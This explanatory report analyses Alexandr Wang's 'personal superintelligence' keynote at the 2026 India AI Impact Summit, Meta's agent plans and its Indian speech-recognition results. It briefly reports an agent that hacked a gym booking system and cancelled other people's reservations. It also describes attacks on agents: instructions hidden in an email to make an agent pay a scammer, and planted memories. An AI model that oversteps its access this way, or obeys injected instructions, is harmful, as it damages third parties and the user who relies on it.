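# Alexandr Wang's "personal superintelligence" speech at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

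## What did Wang say in New Delhi, and in what setting?

On 19 February 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, gave a keynote of just under ten minutes at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and more than half a billion people in India use its apps. Wang set out the company's vision of "personal superintelligence", Meta's name for a very capable AI that knows one user's goals and interests and works for that user. "Superintelligence" alone usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Wang also announced new AI models for that year, and spent a good part of the speech on the objections that Meta profits from keeping people at their screens and that nobody should trust it with such an intimate product.

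### The summit

The meeting ran from 16 to 20 February and was the fourth in a series of global AI summits. The British government started the series at Bletchley Park in 2023, focusing mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Seoul and Paris hosted the next two, and after Delhi a guest on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *Interpreting India* discussed hopes for the next summit, in Geneva. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a shift by the time of the Delhi summit from hazards to spreading the benefits of AI, with India presenting itself as a counterweight to the United States and China.

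This was the first of the summits to take place in the Global South. The organisers built it around three "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress) and a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. Lokmat Times' *India a very positive case study* (2026), a news-agency report, put attendance at more than 110 countries, with around 20 heads of state or government and about 45 ministers. More than 250,000 people registered, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), and attendees complained of long lines and visa trouble. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cancelled at the last minute. Bill Gates withdrew a few hours before a keynote planned for Thursday, the day Wang spoke.

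Dependence on American technology was a concern in Delhi. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that countries may rely on a partner they trust, but should otherwise prepare a "Plan B". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made clear in his own address that the US government had little interest in global governance of AI. So Wang, an executive of an American company, was asking for partnership from governments that were weighing how much of it they could safely accept.

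### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*. *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he left the university after his first year and was a billionaire at 24. The moderator in Delhi introduced him as the youngest billionaire in history, a claim that could be true only of those who did not inherit their money. Scale's core business was data labelling, in which contractors around the world annotated the examples from which AI models learn. Its customers included Meta and OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

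In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Buying a minority stake also had a legal advantage, because antitrust regulators find it harder to block a deal that is not an acquisition.

Meta's position that spring helps explain the price. In April 2025 the company had released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Many developers found the models weaker than they had expected from Meta's published scores, and Meta postponed the largest version. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026) more than a year later, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was still answering questions about what went wrong.

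On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put all of the company's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang at its head. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight", he wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). He already tied the division to a vision of personal superintelligence in that memo. When Wang spoke in Delhi, the division was less than eight months old and had not yet released a flagship language model of its own.

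### The speech in order

The fullest text of the speech is Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), a machine-made transcript of 1,587 words that contains errors. It misquotes Wang as calling himself a student at MIT, "where I am now the chief AI officer". It also garbles the passage linking tumours and crops, and prints a sentence about the brain twice. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) makes clear that Wang is Chief AI Officer at Meta, and that his point was that a model able to outline tumours in the brain can also outline leaves in a field. But that transcript seems to have been edited, since it has "far more efficiently" where Digital Watch has the more conversational "way more efficiently". Both transcripts give AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for sharing AI datasets and models, as "AI Coach".

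Wang opened with "Namaste" and then described his childhood in Los Alamos, New Mexico, a town that grew around a government laboratory. His parents were physicists, the family talked about physics at dinner, and a boy in the town made balls of plasma in a garage for a science fair. Wang listed subjects that scientists work on there, from genome studies to space exploration, but left out nuclear weapons, which the town is best known for. He said growing up there taught him that anything is possible and that science should serve society, and he gave both lessons as reasons for joining Meta. The first required a company with money and talent, and serving society required one that reached many people. He said three and a half billion people use at least one Meta app every day.

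The argument from reach has substance. Bosworth similarly told Kantrowitz in July that a state-of-the-art model does not win by itself and that Meta's advantage lies in combining it with product, distribution and the consumer experience. Meta had good reason to stress those other three because its last big model had disappointed.

Wang then gave Indian examples, which took up more of the speech than any other subject. Creators use Meta's AI to translate their Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, into the viewer's language. Small businesses set up WhatsApp agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in ten minutes on a phone, and make advertisements with Meta's generative tools. The Indian organisation I-Stem builds voice-first tools for people with disabilities. Wang said more than 20 million such people in India are shut out of education, jobs and digital services.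 Researchers at Ashoka University used SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, to build OncoSeg, which marks tumours and the organs at risk around them. Wang said it does in seconds what takes hours by hand. AgriPoint applied the same kind of model to leaves to help farmers judge the health of their crops.

He then talked about language and Meta's recently released Omnilingual models, which recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages and can adapt to a new one from a few audio samples. He thought live voice-to-voice translation for every spoken language was a few years off, and he imagined it built into glasses. Meta was providing datasets in ten major Indian languages through AIKosh.

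Wang granted that his listeners were used to "grand but vague assertions" from big technology companies. In response, he used these examples to argue that people already get value from Meta's AI, and said this gave the company confidence in what it was building towards. The inference is loose, because even if a model is excellent at outlining tumours, that is very little evidence that an assistant can manage somebody's diet or friendships.

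Wang briefly announced that Meta would release new models that year, the first of them "in the next couple of months", and integrate them deeply with its products. He said only that the first models would be "good", but he thought Meta would be "pushing the frontier" as the year went on. The models that followed, the Muse series, began in April. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026) still placed the series behind its competitors.

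Wang introduced the phrase that made the headlines, "personal superintelligence", more than halfway through the speech. He described it as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and that helps with whatever its user is trying to do. His examples were domestic. The AI could help a person follow a health plan covering diet, exercise and sleep, or put on an event by contacting venues, arranging invitations and tracking progress. It could also free up time for fishing, painting or travel, and help its user "show up as a better friend". That last idea comes almost straight from Zuckerberg's Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which lists being a better friend among the things such an AI would help with. Wang said the AI would do more than handle a person's admin; it would be "an extension of you so you can be you more".

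He then raised the worry himself that companies like Meta really want people "hooked" and "passively staring at screens". He said the whole point of personal superintelligence was the opposite, and spoke of more active lives and deeper relationships. He offered no figures and made no commitment about time spent in the apps. Meta was then defending itself in a Los Angeles trial against claims that its products had fuelled social media addiction and harmed young users.

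Wang said that listeners did not have to take Meta at its word and could instead "take us at our incentives". He reasoned roughly that a personal AI will know its user intimately, so people will not "hire" one from a company that behaves irresponsibly. In a competitive market, Meta would lose customers and public trust if its product failed them, and its rivals would gain. He presented the company's practices as following from these incentives. He said Meta publishes evaluation data and model cards (documents that state a model's intended use, test results and known limits). Before a release it carries out risk assessments and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults. After the release it monitors aggregate trends in how people use AI in its apps. He added that Meta was also using AI to strengthen the checks on its models, but did not explain how.

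Wang addressed the last part of the speech to governments. He described talent, energy, data and compute as the four building blocks of AI, and wanted states and companies to secure access to all four together. He asked for bold national strategies and policies that encourage innovation, and warned against "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". He hoped the technology would suit the particular needs of India, the Global South and the rest of the world, rather than being "one-size-fits-all". He ended by repeating the belief he had opened with, that anything is possible.

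### From the transcript to the headlines

Several news outlets combined the announcement with that closing hope. The Morung Express' *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026) did so in its headline, and the agency story beneath it described Wang as "adding" that the new models would serve local needs. People Matters' *Locally designed AI key to inclusive growth, says Meta AI chief* described a new generation of models with a strong focus on such needs. The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026) went furthest and reported that Meta had designed the coming models specifically for different markets.

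The transcript does not support the claim, made in a headline, that Meta pledged India-specific models. Nearly 700 words, or about four minutes of speaking, separate the two passages, and they cover the vision, the reply on screens, the appeal to incentives and the four building blocks. When Wang said "I want them to serve your needs", "them" referred to "these amazing technologies", meaning AI in general. He added that this would be possible only if the public and private sectors were "on the same side". In February 2026, Meta promised new models soon, inside its own products. Wang wanted AI to fit local needs, but he made that partly the job of governments.

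Other discrepancies are smaller. FinTech BizNews' *Our Vision Is Personal Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that trust, transparency and governance "must move as fast as the models themselves". The closest line in the transcript is that governance "has to keep pace" as models improve, so the quotation is probably a paraphrase. The Pioneer's *Meta’s Wang bats for bold strategies to unlock AI’s potential* has Wang calling for people to work together in "this period of openness", while Digital Watch has "a spirit of openness". The second reads more naturally, but the difference is unimportant.

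On 20 February, The Mainstream attributed to Wang the sentence "India is one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop." It also printed the claim that India is among the few countries where Meta "could scale personal superintelligence very fast". The sentence about India's importance does not appear in the keynote or in Wang's brief remarks at the round table of chief executives with Prime Minister Narendra Modi the same day as the keynote. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* gives a transcript of the round table. There Wang talked about tens of millions of small businesses on WhatsApp and Facebook, public services that citizens in Andhra Pradesh can reach through WhatsApp, and metro tickets bought on WhatsApp, which he thought had passed 100 million in the previous year.

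The Mainstream places the "full stop" remark only "at the summit", and the original session or interview is still unclear. The quotation goes on to claim that India has more consumer AI companies than America. Wang said almost the same thing on 18 February in a public conversation with the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, so the remark may come from that conversation or from an interview in which he repeated himself. It is best treated as a reported quotation, and as a candid one, because it presents India as a place to grow quickly, whereas in the keynote Wang spoke of serving India.

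The talk with Sunak took place at a side event called "Governing in the Age of AI: Sovereignty, Impact and Strategy". Wang called India "a very positive case study", largely because of its talent. According to Lokmat Times, he said he had heard the startup figure at dinner the night before with Indian founders and venture capitalists, where "the statistic was" that India had more consumer AI startups than the United States. Those founders and investors had a stake in the claim being true. TelecomLive's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg’s top-paid employee Alexandr Wang* omits this caveat, and its headline presents the comparison as Wang's own assertion. Wang also told Sunak that a "true acceleration" in technology was beginning and that 2026 would be an inflection point. Sunak focused on public attitudes, contrasting Indian optimism with Western anxiety. In IANS's *India shows robust optimism and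 trust for AI unlike West* (2026), he called closing that gap "as much a policy task as it is a technical one".

### What other AI leaders stressed

Sam Altman of OpenAI also used the word superintelligence in Delhi, but he meant something much larger than Wang did. He said in his keynote that early forms could arrive within a couple of years, and he called for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to coordinate oversight (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, 2026). Wang gave no date and did not ask for such a body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic focused on how slowly companies adopt models that are already very capable (The Core, *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap*, 2026), and at the round table he urged AI companies to share their economic data so that governments could see disruption coming.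 Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the end of 2025, has argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, let alone exceed it.

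## What does Meta mean by "personal superintelligence"?

In Delhi, Altman used "superintelligence" in close to its usual sense, while Wang used it noticeably differently. The Alignment Forum's entry on the subject (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, set a slightly stronger requirement, that the machine beat the best human minds by a wide margin in "every significant cognitive domain". He argued that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, because it would be much better at inventing than they are. He also expected it to be extremely good at persuading and manipulating people. The press uses a looser definition. CBS News' *5 takeaways from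 Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026) describes superintelligence as a theoretical AI with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.

All of these definitions describe ability. They don't specify whom the system works for or what it knows about any particular person, so "personal" is a separate property. A system could know its user thoroughly without being very intelligent, or be superintelligent and know nothing about its user. Meta's phrase combines the two ideas, and its executives have emphasized one or the other at different times.

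### From the letter to the essay

In a short letter published on Meta's website on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was now in sight. (Self-improvement is also Bostrom's route to superintelligence, with each machine designing a smarter version of itself, faster each time.) Zuckerberg thought people should direct this power towards their own aims. He welcomed abundance, but thought it would mean even more for everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helped them reach their goals, create things, have adventures, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. He did not name any specific task it would carry out. He came closest to describing a product when he wrote about glasses, which he expected to become people's main computing devices because they can capture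 what the wearer sees and hears.

In Delhi, Wang added example tasks and kept the letter's idea of an AI that knows its user, along with several of its aspirations. He dropped most of the rest, including systems that improve themselves, the claim that superintelligence was in sight, and the criticism of rivals. In the Digital Watch transcript, he never says "superintelligence" without "personal" in front of it, and in his examples he talks about "your personal AI". He said people would do more if they had "the time and headspace". His definition, an AI that knows you and helps with whatever you are doing, sets no level of ability, so an AI no more capable than a diligent human secretary would meet it.

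Meta's wording was just as modest in April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the public announcement of the first model from Wang's division, described personal superintelligence as "an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere". In a longer post for technical readers with the same main title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta named health as a major application and admitted to gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems", meaning systems that carry out tasks with many steps over a long time, such as organising an event.

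In the summer, Meta again described superintelligence as exceeding human ability. Zuckerberg made the argument first in a Wall Street Journal op-ed in late July, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised, and then in Meta's 6,500-word *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. Within a few years, he wrote, people would use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" to create and discover things. He said early AI answered questions and did routine work, but the coming kind would invent, for example by finding a drug for a relative's disease. He promised everyone a tutor with a PhD in every subject and tools for starting a business. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who wanted more computing power would pay for it through an auction.

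The essay also turns the letter's rather vague companion into "an exceptionally capable personal agent" that works around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. Zuckerberg used "personal" in a stronger sense than Wang had, to mean that the agent should share its user's goals and values instead of Meta's, within legal and safety limits. As an example of what he wanted to avoid, he cited a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the ground that standardised testing was unethical. The essay gives glasses a smaller role, as one of several devices for reaching the agent.

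From then on, Meta often used "personal agent" where it had previously used "personal superintelligence". Wang used the newer term in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Six days later Meta launched an agent called Muse, which it presented in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as "a first step" toward personal superintelligence.

### What Wang's examples need

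The three texts contain five separate ideas: the AI is more capable than people, it knows its user, it acts on the user's behalf, it is always at hand through apps and glasses, and everyone can have it. Wang asserted all of these except the first, which he only implied by using the word "superintelligence."

| Wang's example | Knowledge of the user | Action for the user | Constant presence | Human who could do it |
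|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health plan for diet, exercise and sleep | A lot: habits, injuries, timetable | A little: reminders, changes to the plan | Useful at meals, in training and at night | A dietician and a trainer |
| Putting on an event | Some: guests, budget, tastes | A lot: writing to venues, sending invitations | The agent must keep working while the user is away | An event planner |
| Time for fishing, painting or travel | Some: which chores take up the week | A lot: doing the chores | Little | A personal assistant |
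| Being a better friend | A lot: what matters to each friend | Little, since the friend wants the user | Perhaps a reminder at the right moment | A thoughtful spouse |

None of these clearly needs superhuman ability, though more ability could help. An AI with excellent medical knowledge might connect a user's poor sleep with a new medicine when a trainer would miss it, but a good doctor would see the connection too. Friendship comes closest to Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills, but most people who neglect their friends already know they should call them.

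The examples do need a reliable agent. Suppose that organising an event takes twenty steps, and that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors. It completes all twenty without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 98%. A user who has to check everything saves little time for fishing, so better reliability matters more to Wang's promise than greater intelligence.

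An ordinary chat assistant with memory already covers part of the list. It can write a health plan and remember next month that the user has a bad knee, but it waits for the user to open it and cannot write to a venue. Wang's version differs by taking action and continuing to work between conversations, though by mid-2026 those features were common among leading systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) described the best agents as planning and carrying out long sequences of actions, using outside services and keeping memory across sessions. Meta's idea could still differ from these systems in its superhuman ability and its availability to everyone.

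### How an AI comes to "know" someone

Training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Millions of people then use the same parameters, which don't change as the model talks with them. Each reply depends on those parameters and on the context, which is the text, images and sound the model receives as input at that moment. To tailor replies to a user, other software therefore has to find the relevant facts about that person and put them into the context. Without those facts, the model would respond to someone who has used it for three years as it would to a new user.

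The simplest source is stored memory. During a conversation, the system writes short notes to a database, such as "allergic to nuts" or "half-marathon in November", and it searches them before later replies. A common method turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system does the same with the user's new question and copies the closest notes into the context. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes memory as the change from a "stateless tool" to a "learning collaborator". It also warns that attackers can plant memories that influence the system after the original context is gone.

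Connected accounts work differently, because the system need not memorise their contents. The user gives it permission to read a calendar or mailbox. When it needs information, such as every free Saturday in November, it queries the account and the answer goes into its context. It needs further permission to act. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, told readers to think of Muse as a computer on Meta's servers that can control their email, calendar or health information on command.

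Cameras and microphones give the assistant context that users wouldn't bother to type. The system converts pictures and sound into numerical input that the model can process along with words. In one of Meta's April demonstrations, the assistant ranked the snacks in a photograph of an airport shelf by protein. Glasses could provide this kind of context all day, which is why Zuckerberg emphasized them so heavily in the letter.

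The last source is inference from what the user has watched, saved, bought or skipped. Meta is well placed to do this because it owns the apps where much of this behaviour happens, and its shopping assistant already draws on the creators and communities that people follow. But these inferences are guesses, and they are much better at identifying interests than goals. Someone who watches baking videos until two in the morning is clearly interested in baking, but their goal may be to get to bed by eleven. Wang promised an AI that knows both interests and goals, but it will mostly depend on users to tell it their goals.

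His event example shows how the sources combine. Suppose a woman in Pune asks for a dinner for twenty on her father's seventieth birthday.

1. The system searches its memories and finds that her father uses a wheelchair, that two cousins eat no onion or garlic, and that last year's restaurant was too loud.
2. It queries her calendar, which has two free Saturdays, and her mailbox, which has addresses for eighteen of the guests.
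3. She has saved several Reels about coastal cooking, so it infers that she might like a seafood restaurant. A well-designed system would present this to her as a guess.
4. With all of that in its context, the model drafts a plan, a shortlist of five venues and a message to them. She approves the message and the agent sends it.
5. Two days later three venues reply. Their emails prompt the software to run the model again, with the plan and the replies in the context.
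6. She visits the favourite wearing her glasses. The camera picks up two steps at the entrance that the restaurant had not mentioned, and the agent suggests the runner-up.
7. It sends the invitations, counts the answers, asks her for the two missing addresses, and stores the guests' new dietary requirements for next time.

A competent human assistant could do all of this, but at a much higher price. The process can also go wrong in ordinary ways. One cousin may have started eating onions again, leaving the stored note out of date. A scammer posing as a venue could hide instructions in an email to get the agent to pay a deposit. And much of the information the system stores about the user is really about her father and cousins, who haven't agreed to this. The example is close to Meta's plans, since in September Meta advertised that Muse could suggest a dinner party menu and remember friends'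 dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

### Empowering people or automating work

In the letter's sharpest passage, Zuckerberg wrote that some others in the industry want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead put the power in people's hands. He named no company, and most of those he might have meant would not accept the description.

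In the essay, Zuckerberg argued that people disagree about what makes a good life, so neither a group of experts nor an AI can settle it for them. He also ranked invention above automation, because a person can ask only so many questions in a day, while the number of useful things an AI could invent for that person has no limit. Similarly, he argued that computing power will always be finite, so using it to replace existing workers would be a waste if it can produce very valuable new things. But a firm will also value saving a thousand salaries, so the argument depends on which use returns more, and Zuckerberg gave no estimate of either return.

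Wang left the contrast out of his speech, and his examples suggest why it is hard to maintain. The agent that finds the venue does an event planner's job, and freeing up time for fishing means automating something else. The difference in Zuckerberg's scheme is who gives the orders and who benefits, since machines take over work in both futures. He partly accepts this in the essay, where he expects companies to shrink and small groups of people with agents to run sizeable businesses. He hopes there will be many more such businesses. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, thinks Meta's label describes the opposite of what the company is doing. In AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026), he calls Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment".

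The word "centrally" could also describe Meta's own plan. If a hundred million people used Meta's personal superintelligence, they would all be using one Meta model on Meta's infrastructure, with a separate set of memories for each person. *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on Huxiu, calls this the plan's central contradiction, because infrastructure on that scale favours the largest companies and could leave the industry more concentrated than before. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, likens the arrangement to a terminal on "the king's computer". Daly also argues that control by an elite and distribution by Meta are not the only options, since governments could require audits, regulate high-risk uses and make companies liable for harm.

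Meta has two answers. It promises a fully private mode in which even the company cannot see a user's information, and it has gone back to releasing open-weight models, starting with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. Privacy is worth having, but it gives users no say over the model, the price or whether the service continues. Open weights give users much more control, because nobody can take away a model they have already downloaded. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told AsiaOne that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would gain if everybody used its designs. The Week's *Meta* (2026) reports a harsher view of Meta's motive from the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who thinks the company lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it "failed to build a competitive one".

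An agent that serves one person's goals can also override other people's. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and cancelled other customers' bookings. It was loyal to its user in a narrow sense, and Wang's health plan would involve similar errands. Zuckerberg's legal and safety limits would have to rule out such behaviour, but his main answer is that widely distributed agents would keep one another in check.

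### A large label on a small product

On the day of the letter, Goldman (2025) asked in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* why so much money had produced such an underwhelming pitch. Meta had offered top researchers hundreds of millions of dollars on top of the Scale deal, yet Zuckerberg seemed to imagine superintelligence as Ray-Bans that make the wearer a better friend. Altman, by contrast, talked about redesigning society, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted to unlock the secrets of the universe. Goldman wondered whether Meta should at least mention curing cancer.

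Wang did talk about cancer in Delhi, but he was describing Indian researchers' work with an existing Meta model, several minutes before he got to personal superintelligence. Goldman's objection applies even more to his speech than to the letter, since the letter at least discussed how powerful the technology might become. The August essay partly answers the objection with passages on new drugs, personalised therapies and faster trials. Zuckerberg then describes his own agent, which monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback, and each weekend plans a recipe for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. This is a believable account of what such agents are good for in 2026, but it is still the product that Goldman found too modest for its name.

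Meta's defence is partly that helping with small things is the main aim. In the letter, Zuckerberg said outright that helping individuals would probably mean more than abundance. This position is respectable, because saving a billion people an hour a day could be worth more than many discoveries, but "personal assistant" would describe that kind of help well. The company also says that each release is only a first step. No present product can refute that claim, so it means little without a date or a threshold. Wang gave neither for personal superintelligence, and Zuckerberg offered only "the next few years".

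Meta's rivals also sell assistants to individuals. Albergotti compared Muse with what "vibe coders", people who write software by instructing an AI, already do with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code. This weakens the essay's claim that most other labs build for companies and governments while Meta builds for people. Meta replies that its agent needs no technical skill and suits billions of users. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the launch as a bet on simplicity and trust.

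Some evidence supports Meta's reply. According to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026), Muse was one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, whereas agents such as OpenClaw were popular with programmers but not with the wider public. Muse's tasks also resemble the ones Wang listed, with SecurityWeek mentioning emails, travel bookings and a year-long exercise plan. But Muse was not yet available to "everyone", since it launched only in the United States and Wang's Indian listeners could not use it.

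## How well does Meta's language technology serve India?

*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu et al., 2026) counts 22 official languages in India and more than 700 living ones. In his Delhi speech, Wang offered their speakers Omnilingual speech recognition, automatic translation of Reels, datasets on AIKosh and, at some later date, live translation in glasses. These depend on three separate technologies. Recognition turns speech into text, translation turns that text into another language, and synthesis turns text back into speech. The Omnilingual models that Meta released do only speech recognition.

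### How Omnilingual turns speech into text

Meta released Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition) in November 2025, three months before the speech. The paper *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an encoder converts sound into lists of numbers that represent the speech, and a decoder converts those numbers into letters.

Most languages have far more recorded speech than transcribed speech, so Meta first trained the encoder on about 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts. The training method, wav2vec 2.0, cuts the audio into 25-millisecond slices and hides some of them. For each hidden slice, the encoder has to pick the real one from a set that also includes 100 wrong slices from the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn how speech sounds fit together, and much of what it learns from one language applies to others.

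Meta then added a decoder and trained the whole system on transcribed speech. It built two kinds of decoder. The simpler one is a single layer that matches short stretches of sound to characters. The other works like the language model in a chatbot and produces each character from the audio and the characters before it. It is slower but more accurate, and users can specify the language and script, which helps with a language like Urdu that people write in more than one script.

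Keren and colleagues report a total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech in 1,690 languages, but the components they list add up to about 177,700 hours. Most of the speech came from Meta's internal collections, licensed datasets and partners. Meta also commissioned 3,350 hours in 348 languages, paying native speakers to talk about questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances.

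### Adding a language with a few examples

When Wang said that a few audio samples were enough to add a language, he left out that each sample needs a transcript.

Meta trained a special version of the model for this. In each training exercise, the model received several recordings with transcripts in one language, then transcribed another recording in the same language. After training on many languages this way, it could use such examples to work out the spelling of a language that was absent from its training. The examples go into the model's context, as a personal assistant's stored memories do.

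Keren and colleagues measure the results mainly by character error rate. This is the number of characters that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to correct the transcript, divided by the number of characters in the correct version (N):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The paper gives an example from a model that had no German in its training. The speaker says "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), which has 22 characters including spaces. Without examples, the model writes "vas komt als nekstes". The first letter is wrong, an "m" is missing, and the last word has three errors, for a character error rate of 5/22, or 23%. With examples, the model writes "was komt als nächstes", which is missing only the "m", for an error rate of 4.5%.

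Word error rate applies the same formula to whole words. The first attempt scores 75% and the second 25%, since one word in four is wrong. A transcript can therefore have a low character error rate and still contain many wrong words. This matters when comparing Meta's figures with those of Indian researchers, who mostly report word error rate.

Keren and colleagues tested 32 languages that they had kept out of training. The average character error rate was 31.0% without examples and 14.4% with ten, the most they tried. So Wang's claim is true, but even with ten examples, about one character in seven is wrong. This could be good enough for searching an archive of folk tales, though it is much too inaccurate for a medical record.

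A community that can record and transcribe several hours of speech can get better results by training a model further. Keren and colleagues did this with 7.6 hours of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives and the Indian island of Minicoy, and reduced their smallest model's error rate from 19.2% to 5.5%. According to Meta's *Model Card for omniASR-LLM-7B*, the models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Indian companies and universities can adapt them and sell the result. That freedom may well be more useful to them than the few-example method Wang mentioned.

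### Meta's own results

Meta announced that its largest model had a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the languages. The error rate depends heavily on the amount of training data. It averaged 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% for those with less than ten hours, and only 36% of the languages with less than ten hours had a rate below 10%.

These averages also depend heavily on one collection of recordings, MMS-lab, because it covers more than a thousand languages. Meta assembled it for an earlier project, and *Scaling Speech Technology to 1000 Languages* explains that the recordings are readings of religious texts. The sound is clear, and there are only a handful of speakers per language. Spontaneous speech is much harder to recognize. On the newly collected recordings, which include a lot of natural conversation, the average error in languages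 new to the system was 22.6%.

Keren and colleagues do not give separate figures for Hindi, Bengali or Tamil. They report an average of 7.3% for 22 Dravidian languages, the family that includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, and 18 of the 22 were at or below 10%. The Indo-European average was 9.1%, but that group of 209 languages includes Spanish and Icelandic as well as Hindi and Bengali, so the average is of little use for judging performance in India. Hindi had more than 50 hours of training speech, while Kashmiri, also an official language, had less than ten.

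### Tests on Indian phone calls

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 speech recognition systems, including Meta's, on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. The recordings came from 36,691 people, many of them using cheap phones and poor connections. The paper takes a word error rate of 20%, or an average of two errors in a ten-word sentence, as a common threshold for practical use.

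Ordinary word error rates can count correct transcriptions of Indian speech as errors. Josh Talks (2026), the Indian media platform that recruited the speakers, points out that the measure assumes one correct spelling per word and no mixing of languages within a sentence. When a Hindi speaker says "color", for example, either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script of Hindi, would be a correct transcription. The Voice of India test therefore accepts many spellings for each word.

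In August, Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) gave newer results on the same audio. The table compares Meta's largest model with the open model IndicConformer from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, a commercial system from the Indian company Sarvam, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Word error rate (%) | Meta Omnilingual 7B | AI4Bharat IndicConformer | Sarvam Saaras v3 | Google Gemini 3 Pro |
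|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Urdu | 14.8 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Bengali | 20.9 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Marathi | 24.5 | 11.6 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Tamil | 40.6 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| Telugu | 48.7 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| Malayalam | 48.7 | 28.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Odia | 72.3 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 17.9 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 20.7 | 24.5 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 26.3 | 30.3 | 17.9 | 15.3 |

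In the August results, Meta's model had an error rate below 20% in only two of the 14 languages, Hindi and Urdu, while Sarvam's was below 20% in all 14. In Tamil, Meta's model made about four errors for every ten words. It beat AI4Bharat's IndicConformer in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which IndicConformer does not officially support. The April test also included Maithili, in which the AI4Bharat and Sarvam systems had error rates of about 25% and Meta's had a rate of 48%.

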